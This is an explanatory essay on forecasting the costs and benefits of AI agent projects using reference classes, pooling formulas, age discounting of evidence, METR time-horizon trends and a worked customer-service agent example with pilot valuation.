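According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem across a large set of predictions but cannot solve it for one case. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) applies this large-scale approach to data on 21,808 American firms. It groups firms by a characteristic, uses the group's past growth as the forecast for each firm, and checks which characteristic gives forecast distributions closest to the growth that followed.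 Grouping by industry, probably the similarity most managers would think of first, gave the worst forecasts for periods of one to five years. The size of the group mattered little. A follow-up, *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024), groups firms by several characteristics at once.

Nobody can yet run such a test on agents, because it needs thousands of finished cases with the same measure of success, so forecasters have to choose the reference class by judgment.

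### Choosing the class that gives the right answer

That judgment is easy to abuse, as the Edinburgh tram's planners showed with their choice of seven light rail systems. A vendor of agents can take an outside view by citing the median gain of 71% in the Stanford study's ten agentic cases, and an opponent can take one by citing MIT NANDA's 95% figure.

A biased choice of comparison needn't be deliberate. Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke (2013), in *Deciding How to Decide*, observe that people naturally fixate on the comparison that best supports what they already want to do. People also use very few comparisons. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* reports that the head of a major film studio typically used one earlier film to forecast a new film's revenue, and had never used more than two. In a study of private-equity investments, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and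 the outside view*, found that a reference class did better than a few analogies familiar to the decision maker.

The simplest protection is to choose the class before looking at its results, and to give the choice to someone who gains nothing from approval. Calculating the forecast from two or three defensible classes also helps. If the forecasts agree, the choice of class hardly matters. If they give 50% and 25%, as they do for the insurer's sales agent, the manager should see both numbers.

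### The claim that agents have no precedent

A more fundamental objection is that no class fits, because agents are too different from earlier software. The online dialogue *The Outside View’s Domain* satirises people who ignore this possibility. A character named Plato argues that since waking comes out of sleep, life must come out of death. When the other speaker objects that these are different things, Plato accuses him of rejecting the outside view. Pointing out a difference is not always an excuse, because a past record is useful only if the same causes are still at work.

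But managers are too quick to point out differences. For *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg et al. asked the managers of 219 IT projects to rate, from one to ten, how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. Each extra point was associated with 5 percentage points more cost overrun on average, a difference of 45 points between projects rated one and those rated ten. Of the projects rated ten, 37% went more than 75% over budget.

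They then compared the scope, descriptions and start dates of the 59 projects rated seven or more with those of 6,219 other projects. For each of the 59, the same organisation or industry had already carried out a similar project. Five were regulatory compliance projects at banks. Each of these banks had done similar work before, and every other bank in the same jurisdiction was implementing the same type of regulation at the time.

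Another manager gave a ten to installing a standard warehouse software package that the company had already installed at nearly 1,000 other locations. The manager explained that it was the first installation in the Czech Republic. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) calls this localism bias, a tendency to mistake what is new locally for something new everywhere.

The link with overruns is weaker evidence than the precedents. Flyvbjerg et al. conclude that believing a project is unique causes overruns, because managers who think they have nothing to learn from other projects don't try. However, they don't report whether managers rated their projects before or after the overruns appeared, and a manager whose project has gone badly has a motive to call it unique. They also give the size of the effect only for costs, although they collected data on benefits.

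The 59 precedents are a good answer to a manager who says no one has done anything like this, but a less complete one when the technology has a new capability. A match on scope and description shows that a similar project existed, but not that its results would have predicted the new one's. The 59 were also IT projects of familiar types. An agent that processes invoices now has plenty of precedents, including the logistics company in the Stanford study. An agent that does a job no software could do last year has precedents for installing it and persuading staff to use it, but none for how often it gets the job right.

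### What to do when the technology really is new

A technology without precedent can be compared with earlier technologies that were also unprecedented, such as the 44 pioneering chemical plants studied by the Rand Corporation. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, these plants cost more than twice their initial estimates and produced less than planned. They explain that the same companies, with similar incentives, forecast ordinary plants better because they build them more often and so learn more. By this reasoning, pioneering plants are a closer comparison for a company's first agent than for its tenth, which is more like an ordinary plant.

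A company selling a new technology can also be in a familiar commercial situation. In the 1970s the music company EMI entered the medical market with the CT scanner, which one of its own researchers had developed. EMI had little experience of selling medical equipment and took about five years to release a scanner. Competitors with similar technology and established sales networks overtook it, and EMI left the market after losses. McKinsey Quarterly argues that a reference class would have helped. EMI had no earlier CT scanners to compare with, but it could have looked at companies that had entered a market without a sales network.

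Flyvbjerg et al. make a similar argument about text messaging. At a conference, a participant whose company had helped to invent and launch it argued that nobody could have predicted the explosion in its use and that it had no precedent among earlier projects. Others in the audience pointed to the telegraph, the telephone and the fax machine, which would have suggested slow adoption followed by acceleration. This argument is only partly convincing. They chose these forerunners after texting had succeeded, so the list contains no communication technology that flopped. The forerunners also indicate only the shape of the growth curve, not its height.

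The most useful example for agents comes from Sweden. In 2004 the official in charge of decommissioning the country's nuclear power plants needed to know how much money to collect from the industry. The work would take decades, and no other country had done it. The official asked Flyvbjerg for advice, but Flyvbjerg had no data on decommissioning and thought he couldn't help. The official had read his article on cost overruns in roads, bridges, tunnels and railways, and proposed using those figures as a floor. The government would assume that the real risk was higher, start collecting payments based on the floor, and adjust them as it learned more.

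Flyvbjerg et al. don't report how the eventual costs compared with the floor, so the case shows how the reasoning works but not how accurate it is. The reasoning requires a defensible claim about whether the new project is more or less risky than the old ones. Decommissioning a reactor is plausibly riskier than building a road, but the comparison between agent projects and ordinary IT projects is less clear. Agents' newness suggests larger errors, but agent projects are often short, which tends to limit overruns. A company can defend using the record of IT projects as a floor for a large agent project that connects to many systems, but it has less reason to do so for a small, six-week project.

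### Four candidate classes

In practice a company forecasting the return on an agent can choose among four classes.

| Class | Similarity to an agent project | Size | Recorded forecasts | Missing failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All IT projects | Same work of connecting systems, but mostly software that follows fixed rules | About 5,000 for costs, 211 for benefits | Yes, mainly for costs | Cancelled projects |
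| Office automation software | Same benefit (staff time), same need for staff to use it | Perhaps a few dozen in a large company's own files | Yes, if the company kept its business cases | Tools that staff quietly stopped using |
| Earlier machine learning systems | Same unreliable output that people have to check | Many projects, few published results | Mostly vendors' accuracy figures | Models that never reached users |
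| Agent pilots so far | Closest | Ten in the Stanford study, plus the company's own | Rarely | Nearly all, in published cases |

The more similar a reference class is to AI agents, the poorer its records tend to be. The IT class is the best choice for forecasting costs because it is the only one large enough to show how often they reach several times the budget. It is a poor choice for forecasting benefits because it has benefit data for only 211 projects, which are of every kind.

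Office automation is probably the most neglected class. A company that once bought software to scan invoices or route expense claims expected it to save staff time, as it now expects an agent to do. Its files may show the savings projected in the business case and how many jobs it actually cut. Batselier and Vanhoucke found that cost forecasts in construction were most accurate when the reference class was the company's own past projects. The same may hold for agents, since the same managers will decide what to do with the freed time.

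Earlier machine learning systems, such as Epic's sepsis model, are a good warning about accuracy. But companies usually had to train such systems on their own data for each task, while agents are built on a general model. Including failures caused by a lack of training data in the reference class would therefore make agents look riskier than they are.

Agent pilots are the natural reference class, but the published evidence on them is the worst of the four classes. A company's own pilots are much better evidence, provided it records every one it starts, including those it abandons after two weeks. It will have few of them, so it needs a way to combine their results with data from larger, less similar classes.

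Collecting cases takes less time than companies expect. McKinsey Quarterly gives the example of Kalev Sepp, a former special forces officer who in 2004 compiled the strategies and outcomes of 53 counterinsurgency conflicts to compare them with the war in Iraq. The work took him little more than 36 hours.

### Splitting the project into parts

If no reference class fits a whole project, one may fit each part. Flyvbjerg et al. recommend looking for classes this way and quote a project leader at an international bank whose teams had believed their large IT programmes were unique. Once the teams broke the programmes down into tasks, they found that colleagues had already moved systems to new software or knew how long it took to set up a test environment.

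A forecast for an agent can be naturally divided into the links in its benefit chain. Suppose an agent is expected to cost £100,000 to build and bring a yearly benefit of £200,000, assuming staff use it for 90% of suitable tasks. Based on the IT records, 80% certainty of staying within budget requires just under 1.5 times the estimated cost, so the budget becomes about £150,000. The company's last four software launches reached 40, 50, 60 and 70% of the intended use, an average of 55%. If the agent does the same, the yearly benefit falls to £200,000 × 0.55 ÷ 0.9, or about £122,000. There is no such record for the time saved per task, so that estimate has to come from a pilot.

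One weakness of the approach is that multiplying cautious values for every link gives a result that is much too low. If four independent links each have a 20% chance of falling below their cautious value, the chance that all four do is only about 1 in 600. Multiplying typical values and then allowing for uncertainty in the total works better.

The opposite error is to miss problems that don't belong to any one part. Kahneman's colleagues could have estimated each chapter separately and still missed the bureaucratic delays. Records of whole projects include the effects of such problems, so a forecast built from parts needs a check against those records. If the parts imply a benefit ratio of 0.9 and comparable projects averaged 0.5, the forecaster has probably left something out.

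### Structured analogies

Where even the parts have no statistics, experts may remember similar cases. Green and Armstrong devised a procedure called structured analogies to prevent experts from remembering only the convenient ones. An administrator briefly describes the new situation and lists its possible outcomes. At least five experts then work separately. Each first describes as many similar cases as possible without considering how similar they are, then lists the similarities and differences, rates the similarity of each case and states how it ended. To make it harder for the experts to steer the forecast, the administrator derives it from their answers by a fixed rule, such as taking the outcome of each expert's highest-rated case.

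In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) tested structured analogies on the decisions people had made in eight conflict situations. Experts who didn't use the procedure forecast correctly 32% of the time, little better than chance, while forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time. Accuracy reached 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogous cases and had direct experience of the closest one. Experts were no more accurate when they worked together.

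Later tests found smaller gains. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, report that accuracy improved by an average of 8.4% over unaided judgment for events such as epidemics. Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami, in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, gave business students a disguised description of a real space mission and asked them to choose which of five ranges contained the share of its objectives it would achieve. Of the students working unaided, 22.6% chose the right range, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Of those using a simplified version of structured analogies, 27.3% did.

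That difference is very small, since 12 students were right both times, out of 53 the first time and 44 the second. The simplified version also let the students make the final forecast, which removes the procedure's main safeguard. When the students discussed their analogies in groups, four of the seven groups (57.1%) were right, which contradicts Green and Armstrong's finding about collaboration. But this session came a week after the first, with the same question and internet access.

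Structured analogies are therefore an easy way to find cases, but the evidence that they improve forecasts is modest. None of these tests involved forecasting a return or a benefit ratio. For an AI agent, experts may help most by naming failed projects that no database contains.

### Weighting cases by similarity

A reference class normally counts every member equally and everything outside it as irrelevant. Similarity weighting removes this sharp border. Each past case gets a similarity rating, and the forecast is the weighted average of the results:

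*forecast = sum of (similarity × result) ÷ sum of similarities*

Suppose a company plans an agent for supplier invoices and has four earlier projects to compare it with:

| Earlier project | Similarity (0–10) | Benefit ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice scanning | 8 | 0.5 |
| Expense claims workflow | 6 | 0.9 |
| Customer chatbot | 5 | 0.2 |
| New payroll system | 1 | 1.0 |

The weighted forecast is (4.0 + 5.4 + 1.0 + 1.0) ÷ 20 = 0.57. The plain average is 0.65, and a sponsor who mentioned only the expense claims project would forecast 0.9.

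In a study that Courtney and colleagues describe, Lovallo and colleagues tested similarity weighting on film revenues. In online surveys, ordinary filmgoers read a short summary of the plot and stars of each of 19 new films and rated how similar the film was to earlier releases. Forecasts that averaged the earlier films' revenues, weighted by these ratings, were on average twice as accurate as those based on expert opinion and standard regression. They were particularly good at identifying films that would earn little.

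The test used only nineteen films, and films are unusually easy to compare because their revenues are public and everyone measures them the same way. In 2009 Flyvbjerg and colleagues thought the technique might be more accurate than ordinary reference class forecasting, but noted that nobody had yet proved it on infrastructure.

The filmgoers also had no stake in whether a studio made the film. A sponsor who knows how earlier projects turned out can adjust the similarity ratings to raise the forecast. If the sponsor of the invoice agent raises the rating of the expense claims project to 10 and lowers that of the chatbot to 1, the forecast rises from 0.57 to 0.71 without any change in the data. The company should therefore ask people who don't know the benefit ratios to rate the similarity.

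### Pooling a close class with a distant one

A company with a few pilots of its own and a large record of less similar projects can combine them in one formula:

*p = (k × p0 + s) ÷ (k + n)*

Here p0 is the success rate in the large distant class, n is the number of the company's own pilots, and s is how many of them succeeded. The formula treats the distant class as if it were k extra pilots with a success rate of p0.

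Suppose 30% of projects in the distant class succeeded, and the company gives that record the weight of 20 pilots. If 6 of the company's own 10 pilots succeeded, the forecast is (20 × 0.3 + 6) ÷ (20 + 10) = 12 ÷ 30 = 0.40. This is a third of the way from 30% to the company's own rate of 60%, because its 10 pilots are a third of the 30 cases. Kahneman and Tversky's correction has the same form, with r in place of n ÷ (n + k), which is 10 ÷ 30 here.

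The forecast depends heavily on k:

| k | Forecast success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 10 | 45% |
| 20 | 40% |
| 50 | 35% |
| 100 | 33% |

At k = 0 the company ignores the distant class, and as k grows the forecast approaches 30%. More pilots reduce the influence of k. If 60 of 100 pilots had succeeded, the forecast with k = 20 would be 55%.

The right value of k depends on how much success rates vary between technologies of this general kind. If the true rates vary around p0 with a standard deviation of σ, the standard statistical model behind the formula gives:

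*k = p0 × (1 − p0) ÷ σ² − 1*

With p0 = 0.3 and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, k is 0.21 ÷ 0.01 − 1 = 20. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the distant record is much weaker evidence about agents, so k falls to about 4 and the forecast rises to 51%. If it is 5 points, k is 83 and the forecast is 33%. It is easier to discuss whether success rates usually differ by 5 points or by 20 than to say whether agents are "too different" from earlier software.

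Nobody has measured this spread for business software, so k remains a judgment, and people can abuse it as they can abuse the choice of class. A sponsor will prefer k = 5 and a sceptic k = 50, so the company should choose a value before the pilot results come in.

The pilots also have to be separate cases. Ten branches testing the same agent from the same supplier will tend to succeed or fail together and may be worth only two or three independent pilots. The total must include abandoned pilots. If the company had started 15 pilots and left out five that it dropped, the correct forecast would be (6 + 6) ÷ (20 + 15), or 34%, not 40%. "Success" must also mean the same thing in both classes. If projects in the distant class succeed by achieving their expected return, they can't be pooled with pilots judged successful because the users liked them.

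Whether k matters depends on the decision. Suppose a successful agent brings in £250,000 and a failed one nothing. If deployment costs £80,000, the agent pays for itself on average when its chance of success is above 32%, which is true for any k below 140. The company can approve it without settling the argument about precedents. If deployment costs £110,000, the agent needs a 44% chance of success, and k has to be 11 or less. A k that low implies that success rates vary between comparable technologies by at least about 13 percentage points, and a sponsor who says that agents are unlike anything before them should be able to defend that figure.

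## Using old results when models keep improving

The pooling formula gives a pilot that ended two years ago the same weight as one that ended last month. That would be reasonable for road projects, but the models behind agents change within months, so an agent that failed in 2024 may have failed for a reason that no longer exists.

### How fast models have improved

The best-known measure of this change is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to complete software tasks, runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to the agent's success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate for the agent.

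In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months (110 days). At that rate it grows tenfold in a year. The doubling time has also shortened. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

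The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in those estimates could still make a horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Increasing the horizon by the same multiple can also be harder at longer horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

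Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little (*AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026).

| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
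| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and then just slightly. Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months, which is useful to buyers because these companies also sell agents.

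Some forecasters may now be overcorrecting. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the January forecasts for software much too conservative. In November METR reported 27 hours, which is close to Cotra's original median, although the tasks had changed.

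### Why forecasts of gains can still be too high

The last row of Todd's table covers what AI companies earn. Their customers pay that money, so it belongs among the costs in a buyer's business case. On benefits, Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. But forecasts for particular tools and companies have often been too high, as with the medical scribes, the staff cuts that McKinsey's respondents expected and the AI initiatives in IBM's survey.

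Public predictions show a similar split. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers a website's hand-picked list of high-profile predictions, five of which had come due by September. The only correct one was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the four misses were about work: that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and that agents would join the workforce that year. Five hand-picked cases are weak evidence, but they fit the pattern in the rest of the evidence.

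One reason is that test tasks are cleaner than real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a computer can check, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents inside OpenAI completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. These rates imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

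The gap is wider at higher reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark horizons at 80% success with internal data from OpenAI and Google, and found that the benchmark horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. These multiples are uncertain because Naam had to estimate the benchmark horizons from a general index of model ability, and because some of the tasks that researchers delegate may be impossible for anyone. But a company that read a time horizon as the length of job it could hand over would badly overestimate the agent. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

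The other reason is that the benefit depends on several steps, and the agent's success rate is only one of them. Suppose a planner expects an agent to succeed on 60% of tasks, staff to use it for 90% of them, and half of the freed time to turn into money. Multiplying these gives 0.27. The agent then succeeds on 80% of tasks, but staff use it for only 50%, and a quarter of the freed time turns into money, which gives 0.10. The planner underestimated the agent but still forecast almost three times the actual benefit.

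### Links that improve with the model

Better models most directly raise the task success rate, and near break-even a small rise can matter a great deal. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, instructing the agent and checking its work takes 30 minutes, and a person redoes the whole task when the agent fails. The expected saving in minutes is 180 × success rate − 30, so the agent wastes time if its success rate is below 17%. OpenAI's success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. In this example, that doubling would raise the saving from 11 minutes to 53. A small gain on a benchmark can therefore be a large gain in practice, or the opposite, as *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues.

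Better models add less when a deployment is further from break-even. For the invoice agent in the first example, a perfect model would remove the 2.5 minutes of repair and raise the saving per invoice from 4.5 minutes to 7. If nothing else changed, the yearly benefit would rise from £49,248 to £76,608, still 64% of the £120,000 in the business case.

Gains will probably be fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, because developers can train models on them automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. An agent that matches invoices to orders should therefore improve sooner than one that decides which suppliers to keep.

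The price of a given amount of model output also falls. CFG's *Beyond the AI hype* quotes an OpenAI manager as saying that model prices had fallen by 99% in 18 months, which means halving every 2.7 months. But in Bain's figures, the cost of tokens halved over the whole of 2025. The faster figure is probably for models of similar ability, while many customers move to newer and more expensive ones.

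Total bills have gone up in 2026 where use is heavy. Uber spent its yearly AI budget in four months. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of agents in October was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, or more than $500,000 over a working year. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, but a customer with the same habits might. Agent running time per researcher had increased elevenfold, so the price per hour would have had to fall by 91% to keep the bill level.

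### Links that depend on the organisation

A better model does not make people use it. The physicians who had a scribe used it in only a third of visits. Staff also have to know which tasks to give the model. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of checks on training runs but failed in 75% of complex coding tasks for running models. METR similarly found that, among tasks of about the same length, GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third and always failed on another third. A team that learns which tasks its model can do reliably can gain a lot without a new model, and The Rundown AI notes that better choices about what to delegate may explain part of OpenAI's improvement.

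Checking may become a bigger burden as models improve, because they produce more to check. In October OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Code review limited the gains from agents in the firms that Chen and Stratton studied. An organisation can save time by checking only a sample, but its managers have to accept the risk of missed errors, and in medicine or finance a regulator may have to as well.

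OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents are succeeding more often at harder tasks, but adds that overall progress probably won't keep up with these measures because research has many other bottlenecks. People at OpenAI also still set priorities and decide whether to deploy a system. Few companies have staff who know agents better, so an ordinary firm should expect at least as many delays.

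Model progress has the least effect on the last link, the share of freed time that becomes money. Baslandze and colleagues' survey suggests this share is about a third. If a model frees twice as many hours and the company has no plan for them, the share may fall, because the first few hours are the easiest to use.

### Discounting by age

Forecasters can keep old cases and give them less weight. A simple rule halves a case's weight every h months:

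*weight = 2^(−age ÷ h)*

The age should run from when the company measured the result, since that is when the evidence was current. Suppose a company has four finished agent projects and sets h at six months:

| Age | Weight | Benefit ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 1 | 0.8 |
| 6 months | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 12 months | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| 18 months | 0.125 | 0.3 |

The weighted average is (0.8 + 0.3 + 0.075 + 0.0375) ÷ 1.875 = 0.65, compared with a plain average of 0.50. But unequal weights make the average less reliable. The effective number of cases is the number of equally weighted cases that would give an equally precise average:

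*effective number = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights*

The effective number of projects here is 1.875² ÷ 1.328, or about 2.6, so the company's four projects provide only as much information as 2.6 current ones would. In the pooling formula, the company should use this effective number as n and multiply it by the weighted success rate to get s.

Discounting reduces the influence of old conditions but doesn't remove it. The evidence behind the 0.65 is 4.4 months old on average, so if results are still improving, the forecast will be somewhat too low. Todd made the same kind of error in early 2025, when it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued.

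### Choosing h

With the same four projects, the choice of h changes both the forecast and the amount of evidence behind it:

| h | Forecast benefit ratio | Effective number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.73 | 1.7 |
| 6 months | 0.65 | 2.6 |
| 12 months | 0.58 | 3.5 |
| No discounting | 0.50 | 4 |

Time horizons double every 3.6 months, but that is too short a value for h. It would give a one-year-old case a tenth of the weight of a new one, and a tenfold increase in the length of tasks a model can complete doesn't make an old benefit ratio ten times less relevant. In the invoice example, even a perfect model would raise the benefit by only 56%.

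A better way to set h is to compare how fast results change with how much they ordinarily vary. An old result differs from the one the company is forecasting because projects differ and because conditions have changed. When these two sources of error are equally large, the old case should get about half the weight of a new one, so h is roughly the ordinary spread divided by the speed of change. If benefit ratios have a standard deviation of 0.4 and typically shift by 0.2 a year, h is two years. If they shift by 0.8 a year, h is six months.

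A company with dozens of finished projects could test its choice of h by forecasting each project from the earlier ones, trying several values, and keeping the one with the smallest errors. With only four projects, luck would decide which value came out best. Until a company has enough projects, it should use different values of h for different links. The values below are judgments, since nobody has measured how fast such evidence becomes outdated for agents.

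| Link | Evidence to use | Reasonable h |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | A pilot with the current model | 3 to 6 months |
| Cost per task | Current contract, tokens per task in the pilot | 3 to 6 months |
| Checking time | Pilot, and the company's own rules | 1 to 2 years |
| Share of tasks that staff route to the agent | Earlier software launches | 3 years or more |
| Share of freed time that becomes money | Earlier projects meant to save staff time | 5 years or more |

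Setting h too short discards most of the evidence, and collecting more cases doesn't fully make up for the loss. If h is three months, a company that finishes one agent project every quarter will never have more than 3 effective cases, however long it keeps records. The limit is 5.8 at six months and 11.6 at a year. Three cases have a 51% chance of including no severe benefit shortfall, even though about one IT project in five has one.

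The newest cases can also be misleading. Among projects that started six months ago, only the quick ones have finished, and errors that the agent let through may not have surfaced yet. A short h gives most weight to these cases. A sponsor whose latest pilot went well will prefer a short h, so the company should fix both h and k before it sees the results.

### Whether to ignore old data altogether

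The best argument for ignoring old data is that it comes from a different technology. Giving old cases less weight makes sense when they are a noisier version of new ones, but an agent that could handle one-hour tasks may have lost money on work that a current agent does profitably. METR's trials measured a slowdown in early 2025 and found a probable speed-up a year later. If the effect can reverse direction, an average that includes the old result is biased, and adding more old cases only makes the company more confident in the wrong number. Todd's halfway forecasts are an example of the resulting error. A small pilot would at least measure the effect of the current model.

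This argument is right for task success. A pilot can test hundreds of tasks in a few weeks, and a failure rate from 2024 adds little to that. The argument is much weaker for the rest of the chain, because most of the work on data, processes and staff habits still has to be done when a new model arrives. Claims that agents were ready were also common before 2025, but according to AI Forecast Ledger, the prediction that they would join the workforce that year did not come true on time.

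Discarding old records also forces forecasters to rely on the inside view for figures that a short pilot can't provide. A pilot of a few weeks cannot show whether staff will still use the agent after a year, or whether the company will turn the time saved into money. Current models are too new to have long records, since any project with a full three-year return today started in 2023 or earlier.

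## A worked forecast for a customer service agent

Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 customer calls, chats and emails a year, and each costs $5 to handle. It plans to have an AI agent resolve 30% of these contacts for two years, which would save 1,000,000 × 0.3 × $5 × 2 = $3.0 million. The agent would cost $0.8 million to build and $0.6 million a year to run, or $2.0 million in total, so the forecast return is 50%. These inputs and the probabilities in the next table are illustrative. Published figures replace some of them later.

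### Twelve possible results

The company gives the benefit ratio four possible values and the cost ratio three, and assumes that the two ratios are independent. The 40% chance of meeting or beating the benefit forecast lies between the success rates in the IBM and Genpact surveys (25% and 49%). The 10% chance of costing four times the forecast represents the IT projects that cost more than twice their estimates, about one in ten of those on record. The table gives the benefit minus the cost for each combination, in millions of dollars.

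| Benefit ratio (probability) | Cost ratio 1.0 (70%) | Cost ratio 1.4 (20%) | Cost ratio 4.0 (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (25%) | −2.0 | −2.8 | −8.0 |
| 0.5 (35%) | −0.5 | −1.3 | −6.5 |
| 1.0 (30%) | +1.0 | +0.2 | −5.0 |
| 1.5 (10%) | +2.5 | +1.7 | −3.5 |

The average benefit ratio is 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 1.0 + 0.10 × 1.5 = 0.625, so the expected benefit is $1.875 million. The average cost ratio is 0.7 + 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.1 × 4.0 = 1.38, so the expected cost is $2.76 million. The expected result is a loss of $0.885 million.

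Only four of the twelve combinations are profitable, those with a benefit ratio of at least 1 and a cost ratio of 1.4 or less. Their combined probability is 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%. The most likely result, with a probability of 24.5%, is a loss of $0.5 million, which is also the median.

To see the effect of the cost tail, suppose that the costliest 10% of cases come in at 1.4 times the estimate instead of four times. The average cost ratio falls to 1.12 and the expected loss shrinks to $0.365 million, so the extra cost in those cases accounted for more than half of the original expected loss. But the chance of a gain rises only from 36% to 40%. The tail therefore matters much more to a manager estimating the average return than to one estimating the chance of a gain.

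### What a pilot is worth

Suppose the company can spend $0.2 million on a pilot that reveals the benefit ratio before it commits the $2.0 million. The pilot gives no information about cost, so the company still expects to pay $2.76 million if it goes ahead. It should therefore deploy the agent only if the benefit ratio is above 2.76 ÷ 3.0 = 0.92.

With a probability of 60% the pilot shows a ratio of 0 or 0.5, and the company stops, having lost only the cost of the pilot. With a probability of 30% the ratio is 1.0 and deployment is worth 3.0 − 2.76 = $0.24 million on average. With a probability of 10% it is 1.5 and deployment is worth $1.74 million. The expected result is:

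*0.3 × 0.24 + 0.1 × 1.74 − 0.2 = +$0.046 million*

The pilot turns an expected loss of $885,000 into an expected gain of $46,000. Because the company could also have rejected the agent and lost nothing, the pilot is worth $246,000 before subtracting its cost, rather than the full $931,000 difference, so the company should pay no more than $246,000 for it. About 70% of this value comes from the one case in ten where the agent beats its forecast by half. If the company thought such a result impossible, the pilot would cost more than it was worth.

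A pilot also makes a gain less likely. After paying for the pilot, the company gains in 30% of cases and breaks even in another 6%, whereas without a pilot it gains in 36%. The pilot's advantage is that it makes large losses less likely. The company builds the agent in only 40% of cases, so the chance of a fourfold cost falls from 10% to 4%.

### Changing the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Results are in millions of dollars.

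| Assumption | Deploy at once | Pilot first |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.89 | +0.05 |
| Fourfold costs occur only when the benefit is zero | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| Vendor charges for each resolved contact | −0.44 | +0.11 |
| Pilot has a correlation of 0.8 with the result | −0.89 | −0.07 |
| Agent runs for three years | −0.78 | +0.39 |
| Company stops the project once it has spent $4.0 million | −0.67 | +0.07 |
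| Company switches off a weak agent after six months | −0.53 | +0.05 |

The assumption that costs and benefits are independent affects only the chance of a gain and the value of the pilot. The expected result of deploying at once is the average benefit minus the average cost, whether or not the two are related. If the same faults that ruin the benefit also cause the fourfold costs, a pilot that screens out useless agents also screens out the expensive ones, which makes it worth much more. But high costs may instead go with high benefits. Uber's bill tripled because its engineers used their agents so much. If the fourfold costs occurred only with the best benefit ratio, the company would have to reject its most popular agents, and the pilot would again be worth about $0.05 million more than it cost.

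Some contracts tie cost to benefit. Fin, a customer service agent from the software company Intercom, costs $0.99 per outcome. At 300,000 resolved contacts a year, the fees come to $297,000, just under half of the planned running cost. An agent that resolves nothing costs almost nothing in fees, and the vendor bears the risk of extra model calls. This contract halves the expected loss from deploying at once, because the fees fall along with the benefit and the risk of large cost overruns applies only to the rest of the running cost.

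But Fin can bill for an outcome without saving the company a contact. It charges when it completes a procedure that the company has set up to end with a handoff to a person. It also counts a conversation as resolved if the customer doesn't reply within 24 hours of its last answer, even if the customer left in frustration. If that customer comes back to the same conversation, Fin deducts the charge. If the customer phones instead, the company will probably pay both the fee and the $5.

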